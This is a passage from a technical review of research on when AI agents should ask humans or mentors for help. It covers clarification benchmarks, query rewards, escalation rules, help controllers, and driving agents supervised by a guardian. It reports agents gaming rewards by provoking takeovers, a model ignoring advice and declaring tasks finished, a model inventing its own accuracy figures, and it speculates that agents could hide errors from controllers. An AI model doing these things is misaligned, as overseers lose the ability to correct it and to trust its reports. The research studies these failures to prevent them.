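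The researchers then told the agents that they "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise. Codex went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to asking 4.7, and its success rate rose to 53%. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same instruction and 15% with the best instruction the researchers found. It responded more to a rule against inferring missing answers from the existing code, so an instruction that works for one agent may do little for another.

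Telling an agent to ask questions is also bound to look good on HiL-Bench, because every task has at least three gaps. In ordinary work, where many requests are complete, the same instruction could lead to many needless questions. The benchmark counts irrelevant questions but has no tasks where the agent shouldn't ask anything.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve the questions of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1 gives a single number for a whole task, which tells the model little about which questions were good. They replaced it with a shaped reward, meaning one that gives points along the way. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted an unfilled gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also gained the fraction of gaps it had found:

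$$\text{reward} = 0.3 \times \text{hits} - 0.1 \times \text{misses} + \frac{\text{gaps found}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

Finding all five gaps with five questions earns 2.5 points. The agent that found four with 50 questions would get $1.2 - 4.6 + 0.8 = -2.6$, and one that never asked would get 0. Trinh and colleagues describe a gate that withholds the final points from an agent that finds no gaps, but it has no effect because the fraction of gaps found is already zero. The scoring discourages silence only by giving points for good questions, so a model whose questions nearly all miss still scores highest by not asking.

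In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final point, or 0.55, and a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of a hit is above $0.1/0.65$, or about 15%.

Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of each kind. On the kind of task each version was trained on, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% for SQL and from 4% to 21% for software. The success rate also rose, from 11% to 24% for SQL and from 1% to 7% for software, although the reward gave no points for solving the task. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, the gains in success rate amount to about four more solved tasks for SQL and two more for software.

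Each version also asked better questions in the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though it improved less there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, rather than just learning rules of thumb about databases or code. The transfer supports this, but both kinds of task used the same tool and always contained gaps, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning that tasks in this format call for questions. A test on tasks without gaps would help separate the two explanations.

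As with the household robot, the reward works only because someone already knew which questions the agent should ask, here the annotators who made the gaps.

### What other rewards pay for

One alternative is to reward the model for a question according to how much the reply helps. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used a method of this kind, called CIGAsk, to train models to answer questions such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table that gives figures for two years. The model could first ask a simulated user which year they meant.

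CIGAsk measures a reply's "counterfactual information gain" with a frozen model, a copy that doesn't change during training. The frozen model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{correct answer with the reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer without it})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the gain is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Training multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.48 points. The copy is frozen, so the model can't raise its score by changing how the copy evaluates replies. The method needs the correct final answer to each training question, but nobody has to rate the questions the model asks.

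This reward doesn't distinguish between questions that only the user can answer and questions the agent could have settled alone. If the user is willing to do the arithmetic, asking for the result may earn more than asking which year they meant. CIGAsk limits this with a second reward based on labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 if it doesn't, or if it asks about a clear one. It can still increase its reward by asking for more help than it needs on an ambiguous question.

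On the financial questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked. An untrained model that was only prompted to choose between asking and answering asked more often about clear questions (41%) than about ambiguous ones (33%). CIGAsk also raised the final answers' score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.58 to 0.80.

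Asking for clarification on 26% of clear questions still means a lot of interruptions, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions in that proportion, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 60% of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

Other designs reward the question itself, whatever the reply. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to help users with tasks such as booking a restaurant. The model earned up to one point for putting its reasoning and its question in the required format, plus points from another language model that rated the question, but nothing for completing the task. The rating was based on whether the question was relevant, clear and specific, whether it followed from the conversation, and whether it moved the task forward.

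An obvious way to exploit the reward is to ask a well-phrased question whose answer doesn't matter. A turn without a question earns only part of the format point, so the reward also favours asking even when the request is already clear. The model didn't seem to exploit this in testing. Its success rate on a standard set of booking conversations rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above the 44% of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, and the conversations didn't get longer. But the training conversations focused on requests that needed clarification, so asking was generally useful there.

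*Clarify or Answer* (January 2026) rewards questions for their form and novelty. A model can earn this reward by finding a new way to ask something unimportant. Rewarding form or novelty may still help early in training, when a model doesn't yet produce usable questions, but it doesn't teach the model which answers it needs.

### Telling the agent what a mistake costs

None of these rewards depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) stated that harm in the instructions. They had eight language models predict outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They also told each model how accurate a simple prediction was in similar cases. The model then either acted on its own prediction or escalated the decision to a human, which amounts to sending a query.

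By the $pL > c$ rule, the model should act only if its chance of being right is above $1 - c/L$, which is 75% when a mistake is four times as bad as a query. When they weren't told how bad a mistake or a query was, the models behaved as though they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once accuracy passed about 53%, but GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

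DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs had almost no effect on Qwen unless the model also reasoned before deciding. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen then predicted more accurately but also escalated less.

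Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen how to find the stated accuracy, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Qwen then made the right choice almost 100% of the time, with mistakes costing from 2 to 50 times as much as escalating. It did so even for film recommendations, which weren't in its training examples.

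The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stopped telling it how accurate it was, its share of right choices fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. When a mistake cost four times as much as a query, the threshold for asking was close to the made-up figures, and the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

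The invented figures did little harm when mistakes were far worse than queries. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a query, the threshold is 98%, so an agent that believes it is 85% accurate will ask. Knowing that the stakes are high can therefore make up for a poor estimate of accuracy.

### When one gap matters more than the others

Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, regardless of the stakes. This is reasonable within HiL-Bench, because any unfilled gap makes the solution fail and the annotators excluded purely cosmetic details. Outside the benchmark, some failures are far more serious than others.

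Suppose a task has four gaps. Three concern the format of a report, and each wrong guess loses 1 point. The fourth concerns which customer records to delete, and a wrong guess loses 1,000 points. One agent asks about the three formatting gaps and guesses which records to delete. Another asks only about the records. Assume all their guesses are wrong.

| | Asks about formatting | Asks about deletion |
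|---|---|---|
| Relevant questions | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Gaps found | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Ask-F1 | 86% | 40% |
| Shaped reward | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| Loss from wrong guesses | 1,000 | 3 |

The agent that destroys the records gets more than twice the Ask-F1 and three times the reward of the other agent. Weighting each gap by its possible loss would reverse their ranking, because it would then have a recall of 0.3% and the other agent 99.7%. Someone would have to estimate those losses for every gap in the training tasks.

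Precision causes a further problem when a danger is real but unlikely. Before running a deletion, an agent might ask whether it is connected to the live database instead of a test copy. Say that this is an unfilled gap in 2% of tasks, and that in the other 98% the instructions have already settled the matter in a way the agent overlooked. The question is then a miss 98% of the time. In a task with four gaps, its expected reward is

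$$0.02 \times 0.55 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.087$$

so training discourages it, because 2% is well below the 15% break-even point. Yet if a wrong guess in those rare cases would lose 1,000 points, the question saves 20 points on average. Raising the points for that one hit from 0.3 to 5 would be enough to make asking worthwhile, but only if the designer had thought of the danger and put it on the list.

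## Giving the decision to ask to a separate rule or controller

A designer can also have a separate query rule, rather than the agent, decide when to ask the mentor for help. The agent then earns its reward from the task alone. The rule may be a fixed threshold, a classifier, or a small learning program, usually called a controller. One reason to do this is that a language model's own readiness to ask is hard to predict, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.

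### Asking after the mistake

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent can collect it just by running right. When researchers move the coin to the middle, the agent jumps over it and runs on to the wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but doesn't match it in the changed level.

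Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a mentor could prevent this in an agent that had already finished training. The mentor was a second program, trained on levels with the coin moved. Each time the query rule requested help, the mentor's action replaced the agent's for one step. The agent scored 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. They left the penalty for asking out of the reward because the right penalty varies so much between uses, and plotted the average reward against the share of steps with a request. If two rules request help equally often, the one with the higher average reward is better, whatever the penalty per request.

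They first tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty. At each step, the agent's network gives every action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Four of the rules ask for help when a number is too low: the highest probability, the highest logit, or the probability or logit of the action the agent actually picked. The fifth asks when the entropy is too high. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

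$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

With two actions, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 split only 0.06. The thresholds came from the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the first rule asks when the highest probability is lower than in about 80% of training steps.

All five rules did better than no help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. Most requests came after it had passed the coin and reached the far right wall. The rules measure the agent's uncertainty about its next move, and an agent that has always succeeded by running right has little uncertainty about running past a coin.

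Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector. It turns each training observation into a point and learns to pack the points into the smallest possible sphere, so a new observation that lands far from the centre counts as anomalous. The detector did better with the agent's internal representation (the numbers in the second-last layer of its network) than with the game image. With the image, it barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

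A rule that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat all five uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

Two controllers were trained on the test levels themselves, which a designer usually can't do, to find out how much room for improvement was left. Both did far better than every other rule, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

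| What the controller saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first controller had learned to ask about the coin. The second asked near ledges, where the coin often was in these levels, but did not respond to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin, since the agent never needed to notice it. Although the decision to ask is formally separate from the agent, it still depends on what the agent learned to notice, so if they are right, no threshold on the agent's internal state will produce a timely question.

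*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, a follow-up by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), suggests that this isn't limited to CoinRun. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Among controllers trained on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that saw only the agent's internals. Danesh and colleagues also restored the penalty for asking, this time in the controller's reward. For each step under the mentor's control, they subtracted a set fraction of the mentor's average reward per step.

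### Uncertainty in language-model agents

Uncertainty has worked somewhat better for language models. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model did household tasks in a text-based simulation and handed a step to a larger model whenever its perplexity was above a threshold, meaning it had given a low probability to the words it produced. The large model handled only about 15% of the steps. With GPT-5.2 as the large model and Qwen3-80B as the small one, the pair succeeded in 80.8% of tasks, compared with 77.0% with randomly timed handovers and 78.3% when GPT-5.2 did everything. The gaps are small given the statistical noise, but uncertainty beat random timing in every pairing tested. The handovers still came mostly late in a task, because the small model became less certain the further it went wrong.

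Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured directly where help improves the outcome. They took 1,864 task attempts by two agents and reran them from every step before the last, giving one of four kinds of help at that step and letting the agent finish, for a total of about 82,000 reruns. The uncertainty measures together were moderately good at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones, but poor at identifying the step where help would have rescued a failed attempt. For one kind of help, the best single measure had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit, where 1 would be a perfect match.

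Help given at a random step also lowered the average score of attempts that would have succeeded without it, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore trained a controller on the measured benefits and limited how many successful attempts it could disturb. The controller beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based rules by 2.9 points on average. Training it requires replaying the same moment many times, which is easy in a simulated app but impossible after the agent has made a real payment.

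*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the limits of these rules. It derives a bound on how much an agent loses by handing over at the wrong times, based on how accurately the agent's chance of success is estimated. The most damaging errors happen when the agent is confident but wrong, as when it runs past the coin.

### A classifier that calls for help when the agent is stuck

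A robot arm that knocks a mug off the table can't pick it up again, and may go on practising without it until someone notices. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed PAINT, a method that learns to recognize such situations and call a person. They define a state as irreversible if the agent can't get out of it alone, even if a person could easily fix it.

When PAINT calls for help, the person resets the scene and labels the states the robot has been through as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person needs to label only a few. They can check the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which takes about ten checks for a record of 1,000 steps. A classifier learns from these labels, and PAINT calls again when the classifier's estimated probability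 that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5.

The robot also learns to avoid irreversible states. In each of them it receives a reward slightly below the lowest ordinary reward, $R_{\min}$, as if it were stuck there forever. With a small extra penalty $\epsilon$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the total is

$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For $R_{\min}=0$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an action that gets the robot stuck is worth −10.

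PAINT doesn't penalize queries. The robot loses points for getting stuck, whether or not anyone comes, and the classifier learns only to match the person's labels. Even so, calls were rare. PAINT needed 80 in a simulated task with a mug and 124 in one with a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. In a maze, 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 states. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 calls, roughly as many as a version that was told at every step whether it was stuck.

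The method suits mishaps that a person can undo. It calls for help only once the robot is stuck, which is too late for a crash or for deleted records with no backup. The penalty is the only protection against those, and the robot has to reach some irreversible states before the classifier can learn to recognize them. Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier may misclassify irreversible states that first appear late in training, which would delay the call considerably.

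### A controller that pays for advice

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) gave the decision to a controller that learns from the results of asking. In their system, ARIA, a cheaper language model does the work and a stronger one gives advice. Before each new instruction to the cheaper model, when progress stalls, and before the final answer, the controller decides whether to consult the advisor. It can do so up to four times per task.

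The controller sees very little of the task. It knows which of four stages the work has reached, whether the latest output was clean, showed an error or doesn't exist yet, and whether it has consulted the advisor before. That makes $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ states. During training it tries both options in each state and averages the returns that follow. The return is

$$G = Y - \lambda\,\frac{\bar{c}}{\Delta}\,N$$

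where $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, $N$ is the number of consultations, $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of one, and $\Delta$ is the average amount spent per task when consulting at every opportunity. The designer sets the price with $\lambda$. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, $\lambda = 0.10$ makes each consultation cost 0.029 points, so it has to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

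The table shows the results on 50 problems that weren't used in training.

| Who or what decides when to consult | Success | Consultations per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheaper model alone) | 18.0% | 0 | $11.48 |
| Random timing | 28.0% | 2.53 | $17.33 |
| The language model coordinating the work | 29.3% | 0.41 | $15.77 |
| Fixed rule: start, end and stalls | 41.3% | 2.75 | $21.50 |
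| ARIA, $\lambda = 0.10$ | 48.0% | 2.78 | $22.09 |
| ARIA, $\lambda = 0.35$ | 34.0% | 2.03 | $18.78 |
| ARIA, $\lambda = 0.50$ | 29.3% | 1.55 | $16.63 |
| Nobody (stronger model alone) | 62.0% | 0 | $45.90 |

ARIA solved 20 percentage points more of the software problems than random timing did, with only slightly more consultations. In CoinRun, by contrast, random timing was hard to beat. The difference is probably because ARIA's controller had learned from the outcomes of similar tasks, while the CoinRun rules were developed without examples of a moved coin. ARIA's advantage was smaller on a more varied set of terminal tasks, where it scored 34.7% against 30.7% for random timing and tied with the fixed rule. When the coordinating language model itself decided when to ask on the software problems, it asked rarely and made 77% of its requests in the last third of the work.

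Raising the penalty for consultations cut success steeply. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the controller's choices at the higher penalties from training runs collected at $\lambda = 0.10$, without retraining it, so the figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest that the controller dropped consultations that were still worth the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.35$, each consultation loses about 0.10 points, and the new policy returns $0.34 - 2.03 \times 0.10$, or about 0.13. The original policy would have returned about 0.19 at the same penalty.

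ARIA's advisor is a model, so not all of this applies to a human mentor. Subtracting a penalty from the return for each consultation works the same way for both, and good timing should matter at least as much when the mentor's time is scarce. But the advisor reads the whole record at each consultation and doesn't get tired, and a fixed penalty doesn't account for how an interruption affects a person. The controller also needed about 150 training runs, with many consultations made at random to see what happened, which few human mentors would tolerate.

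The cheaper model could also ignore the advice, and this was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on the software problems. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, the model had received the advisor's warning about a problem and declared the task finished anyway. A human who can only answer questions would face the same difficulty, unlike one who can take over.

A separate controller does not always help. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) used a small decision model to tell a coding agent when to check its work or change its approach. The agent had no mentor, but the division of labour was similar. The controller raised the cost per attempt by 19% and left the success rate unchanged at 73.0%. A placebo that gave the same kinds of instruction at random did about as well for less money. The controller was fairly good at ranking finished work by how likely it was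 to be correct, but it underestimated those probabilities. Its estimates averaged 50% when 87% of the work was correct, which led to many needless checks. With only 21 tasks, the evidence is stronger for the cost increase than for the lack of benefit.

### Silence as the default

ARIA's controller stays silent in any state it never visited in training. On a customer-service benchmark, all the unvisited states involved errors. They included every state in which a tool had reported an error and the controller had not yet consulted the advisor, so the controller would stay silent by default after such an error. Most of ARIA's silence is learned, since each trained controller chose to consult in only four to nine of the 24 states. But training provides no evidence that silence is safe in the unvisited states, and because those states are rare, consulting in all of them would probably add little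 to the cost.

*ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), has the opposite default. It trains several copies of a robot's policy on different samples of human demonstrations and treats a state as unfamiliar when the copies disagree about what to do. In unfamiliar states, the robot hands control to a human even if the estimated risk is low, because the risk estimate is reliable only near the situations it was trained on. In familiar states, it hands over control when its estimated chance of finishing the task is too low. A human supervisor sets a query budget, the share of steps on which the robot may call for help, and the method uses it to set the thresholds for disagreement and chance of success. In an experiment where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task, the robots did 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did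 58% better at their own task.

Changing ARIA's default in the same way would still miss most rare dangers. The controller's 24 states are so broad that a command to delete live customer records, coming late in a task after clean output, falls in the same state as a routine edit, one the controller has visited hundreds of times. The score also ignores how serious a failure is, because $Y$ is 0 for any failed task, whether the agent left a typo or destroyed a database. Suppose advice always prevents a disaster that happens once in 1,000 times. If each consultation deducts 0.029 points, consulting raises the score only if the disaster counts for more than 29 solved tasks. The deduction therefore discourages the controller from asking rare but vital questions, just as a penalty for asking discourages an agent.

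A query budget doesn't avoid it either. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that may consult an expert on at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. It should ask when

$$\text{expected loss without the expert} - \text{expected loss with the expert} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is just high enough to keep the share of questions within $\beta$. This is the $pL > c$ rule with $\tau$ in place of the query cost, so a tighter budget works like a higher price.

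### Who has the incentive now

Giving the decision to a separate rule or controller removes the agent's own incentive to avoid asking, provided that the agent's reward includes no penalty for asking. In ARIA and in Danesh and colleagues' benchmark, the controller has that incentive instead, because it gets more reward by asking less. Training creates no such incentive when the rule is a fixed threshold or a classifier trained only to be accurate, though someone still has to choose how readily the rule asks.

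The agent may also learn to manipulate the rule that decides when it asks for help. Neither study tested this, because the CoinRun agent had finished training and ARIA's two language models didn't learn during the experiment. If ARIA's cheaper model kept training for task success, advice would raise its score without any penalty, so it could learn to produce whatever output makes the controller consult the advisor. If it were also penalised for consultations, it could learn to hide errors that would trigger them. Since the advisor reads the agent's record of its work, training could also favour records that make bad work look good.

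A separate controller is at least easier to inspect and correct than a habit learned by a large model. ARIA's whole policy is a table with 24 rows. A designer can read it, change the default for unvisited states, and add a rule that overrides the table and blocks any deletion until a human has answered. Some formal proposals go further and fix the query rule in advance, which makes it possible to prove limits on the harm.

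## Driving agents that provoke the instructor to take over

An agent can gain by provoking its mentor to take over, like a learner driver who earns points for the miles the instructor drives. Researchers reported this problem in a driving simulator in 2021, with a program as the mentor, and later with human mentors.

### How dangerous driving comes to pay

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) paired a learning driver with a guardian, a second program that already drove well. At every step, the guardian calculates the probability that it would choose the agent's action itself, and substitutes its own action if that probability is below a set level. The agent earns points for progress towards its destination and 20 more for arriving, and it keeps the points earned while the guardian drives.

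Suppose the agent swerves towards the edge of the road. The guardian would almost never do that, so it takes over, straightens the car and drives on. The car's progress then earns points, and because the return includes later rewards, training credits some of those points to the swerve. The agent then swerves more often, the guardian drives more, and the agent gets less practice at driving well. Peng and colleagues describe this as deceiving the guardian, though the agent need not intend to deceive.

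Weaker drivers gain more from provoking the guardian to take over. For example, a route might give 100 points for progress and 20 for arriving. If a weak driver drives carefully, it covers 70% of the route before time runs out, and the guardian has to control 5 steps. If it keeps swerving instead, the guardian controls 80 steps and the car arrives. The table shows the undiscounted return for three sizes of intervention penalty.

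| Penalty per step under the guardian's control | Careful driving | Provoked takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 65 | 40 |

Careful driving scores higher once the penalty is above $50/75$, or about 0.67. For a better driver, who could earn 115 points with only 2 steps of help, a penalty of about 0.06 would be enough. The right penalty therefore changes as the agent learns, so it is hard to choose in advance.

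### A limit on takeovers and a penalty that adjusts

Peng and colleagues' method, EGPO, sets a limit instead and lets training find the penalty. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the guardian is in control and 0 if it isn't. The agent should earn as much as it can while keeping the guardian's steps in each episode, or attempt at a route, within a limit $C$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le C$$

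In the experiments, $C$ was 20 and an episode could last 1,500 steps. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for problems with limits, turns this one into a penalty $\lambda$ on each step under the guardian's control:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\left(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t - C\right)\right]$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize this expression and $\lambda$ to minimize it. When the agent exceeds the limit, a larger $\lambda$ makes the expression smaller, so $\lambda$ rises and the penalty grows. When the agent is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and can reach zero.

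The agent also has to foresee takeovers, because a swerve may lead to one several steps later. EGPO trains two critics, networks that estimate what will follow an action. One, $Q$, estimates future reward, and the other, $Q^C$, estimates how many future steps the guardian will control. The policy then favours actions for which

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda Q^C(s,a)$$

is high. Because the two estimates are separate, a change in $\lambda$ affects the agent's choices without the critics having to relearn the value of every action.

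The usual update raises $\lambda$ a little in every round in which the agent is over the limit. The penalty is then at its highest just as the agent gets back within the limit, so it overshoots. It later falls too far and the takeovers return. EGPO avoids these swings with a PID controller, the kind of mechanism that holds a car's cruise control steady. With $\delta$ as the average number of takeover steps per episode minus $C$, the controller sets

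$$\lambda = K_p\,\delta + K_i \sum \delta + K_d\,\Delta\delta$$

The first term depends on the current excess, the second on the total excess over past rounds, and the third on how fast the excess is changing. The designer chooses the three constants.

Peng and colleagues trained the agent on 100 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. In the table, cost is mainly the number of collisions per episode.

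| | Return | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian driving alone | 392.38 | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 388.37 | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO without the PID controller | 338.80 | 0.59 | 67% |
| EGPO without the limit on takeovers | 38.31 | 1.00 | 0% |

The agent trained with the limit drove about as well as its guardian and had fewer collisions. When the agent trained without the limit, its guardian took over extremely often, and in the test the agent drove straight at the edge of the road every time.

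The more likely cause of this result is that the agent had earned reward by provoking takeovers. Alternatively, the agent may never have found out what happens off the road, because the guardian always kept it from leaving. But EGPO also lowers the estimated value of the agent's own choices wherever the guardian took over and raises the value of the guardian's, even in the version without the limit. This should have steered a merely inexperienced agent back towards the middle of the road. Peng and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

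They also prove an upper bound on the expected failures during training. The bound depends on how often the guardian errs and how strict it is, but not on the agent's policy. It therefore holds even for an agent that provokes takeovers all the time, so a safe training record is no evidence that the agent can drive.

### Human instructors and no reward for driving

In a small trial of EGPO on a single map, a human replaced the guardian, and the agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) then introduced HACO, a method built around human takeovers. A person watches the simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel and takes over by pressing a paddle. The agent receives no points for progress or arrival. Whenever the human takes over, training raises the estimated value of the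 human's action and lowers that of the agent's intended action. It then passes these values back to earlier steps.

Removing the points doesn't remove the incentive. The estimated values describe how well the agent and the human do together, so situations in which the human usually rescues the car can still look good. HACO therefore charges the agent for takeovers, using the angle between the agent's action $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$:

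$$\text{charge} = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert \, \lVert a_h \rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If the agent chooses $(0.8, 0.6)$, steering right while accelerating, and the human chooses $(-0.8, 0.6)$, steering equally hard to the left, the penalty is 1.28. If the human instead chooses $(0.6, 0.8)$, steering slightly less to the right and accelerating slightly more, the penalty is 0.04.

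People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. A fixed penalty would punish the correction, whereas HACO's penalty is small if the human does the same thing. But the penalty doesn't depend on the size of an action, so an agent that brakes gently when the human brakes hard receives none. HACO also penalizes only the first step of a takeover, so the penalty is no larger for a long takeover than for a short one.

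After about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps of training, the agent succeeded in 83% of unfamiliar scenes. The human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. Because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down, agents also picked up their caution, driving slowly and giving way often.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) kept HACO's takeover penalty in *HAIM-DRL* and added a second penalty for disturbing the traffic behind. With both penalties, the human drove for about 7,800 of 30,000 steps, compared with about 8,400 for HACO in the same study. Both teams also removed or changed the takeover penalty and tested the resulting agents without a human.

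| | Return | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HACO** | | | |
| Full method | 349.25 | 0.79 | 83% |
| No charge for takeovers | 84.77 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Fixed charge of 1 | 23.23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220.03 | 0.87 | 39.7% |
| **HAIM-DRL** | | | |
| Full method | 354.34 | 0.76 | 85% |
| No charge for takeovers | 82.0 | 1.05 | 2% |
| Fixed charge of 1 | 25.0 | 0.44 | 2% |
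| Fewer, longer takeovers | 219.0 | 0.87 | 39.7% |

Without the penalty, both agents drove straight at the road boundary, as EGPO's agent had. With a fixed penalty, both never left the starting point. Each team ran most of these variations only once. The two teams' results are also surprisingly close for single runs with different human drivers, so HAIM-DRL adds less independent support than the number of rows suggests.

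### Later methods that change the charge or drop it

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) report a more direct case in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. In a preliminary experiment, they gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step under human control, intending to teach it that the human's actions were good. The agent learned nothing useful, however much the human helped, because it could collect the most reward by always behaving badly. They give no figures for this experiment.

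When the human takes over, Peng, Mo and colleagues set the value of the human's action to +1 and the value of the rejected action to −1, then let training spread these values to other steps. They set the values directly because an ordinary reward of −1 for the rejected action wouldn't work. Training needs the next state to estimate the return, and that state is unknown because the human's action replaced the agent's. Their method lowers the value of an action that provokes a takeover, even if the human drives well afterwards, without a separate penalty for takeovers.

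In MetaDrive, this method succeeded in 85.7% of test episodes after 40,000 steps, 37% of which the human drove. HACO succeeded in only 13.9% in the same comparison, far below the 83% in its original experiment. The comparison ran HACO only once and used a keyboard instead of the original steering wheel, but the gap suggests that HACO's success depends heavily on who intervenes and how.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a way to reward human-controlled steps safely. They wanted a robot arm to explore the kinds of action that people demonstrate when they take over, so they added a bonus $b$ to those steps. With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards to the action that triggered the takeover. At $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an action that brought on a 20-step takeover could gain up to about 18 points. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns only from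 the task reward. The other guides the policy and learns towards the target

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

which includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic. The bonus therefore never reaches the step before the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the separation was critical for stable training, and their success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods. This supports the driving studies' account of how provocation starts, in a different kind of machine and from a largely separate group of researchers.

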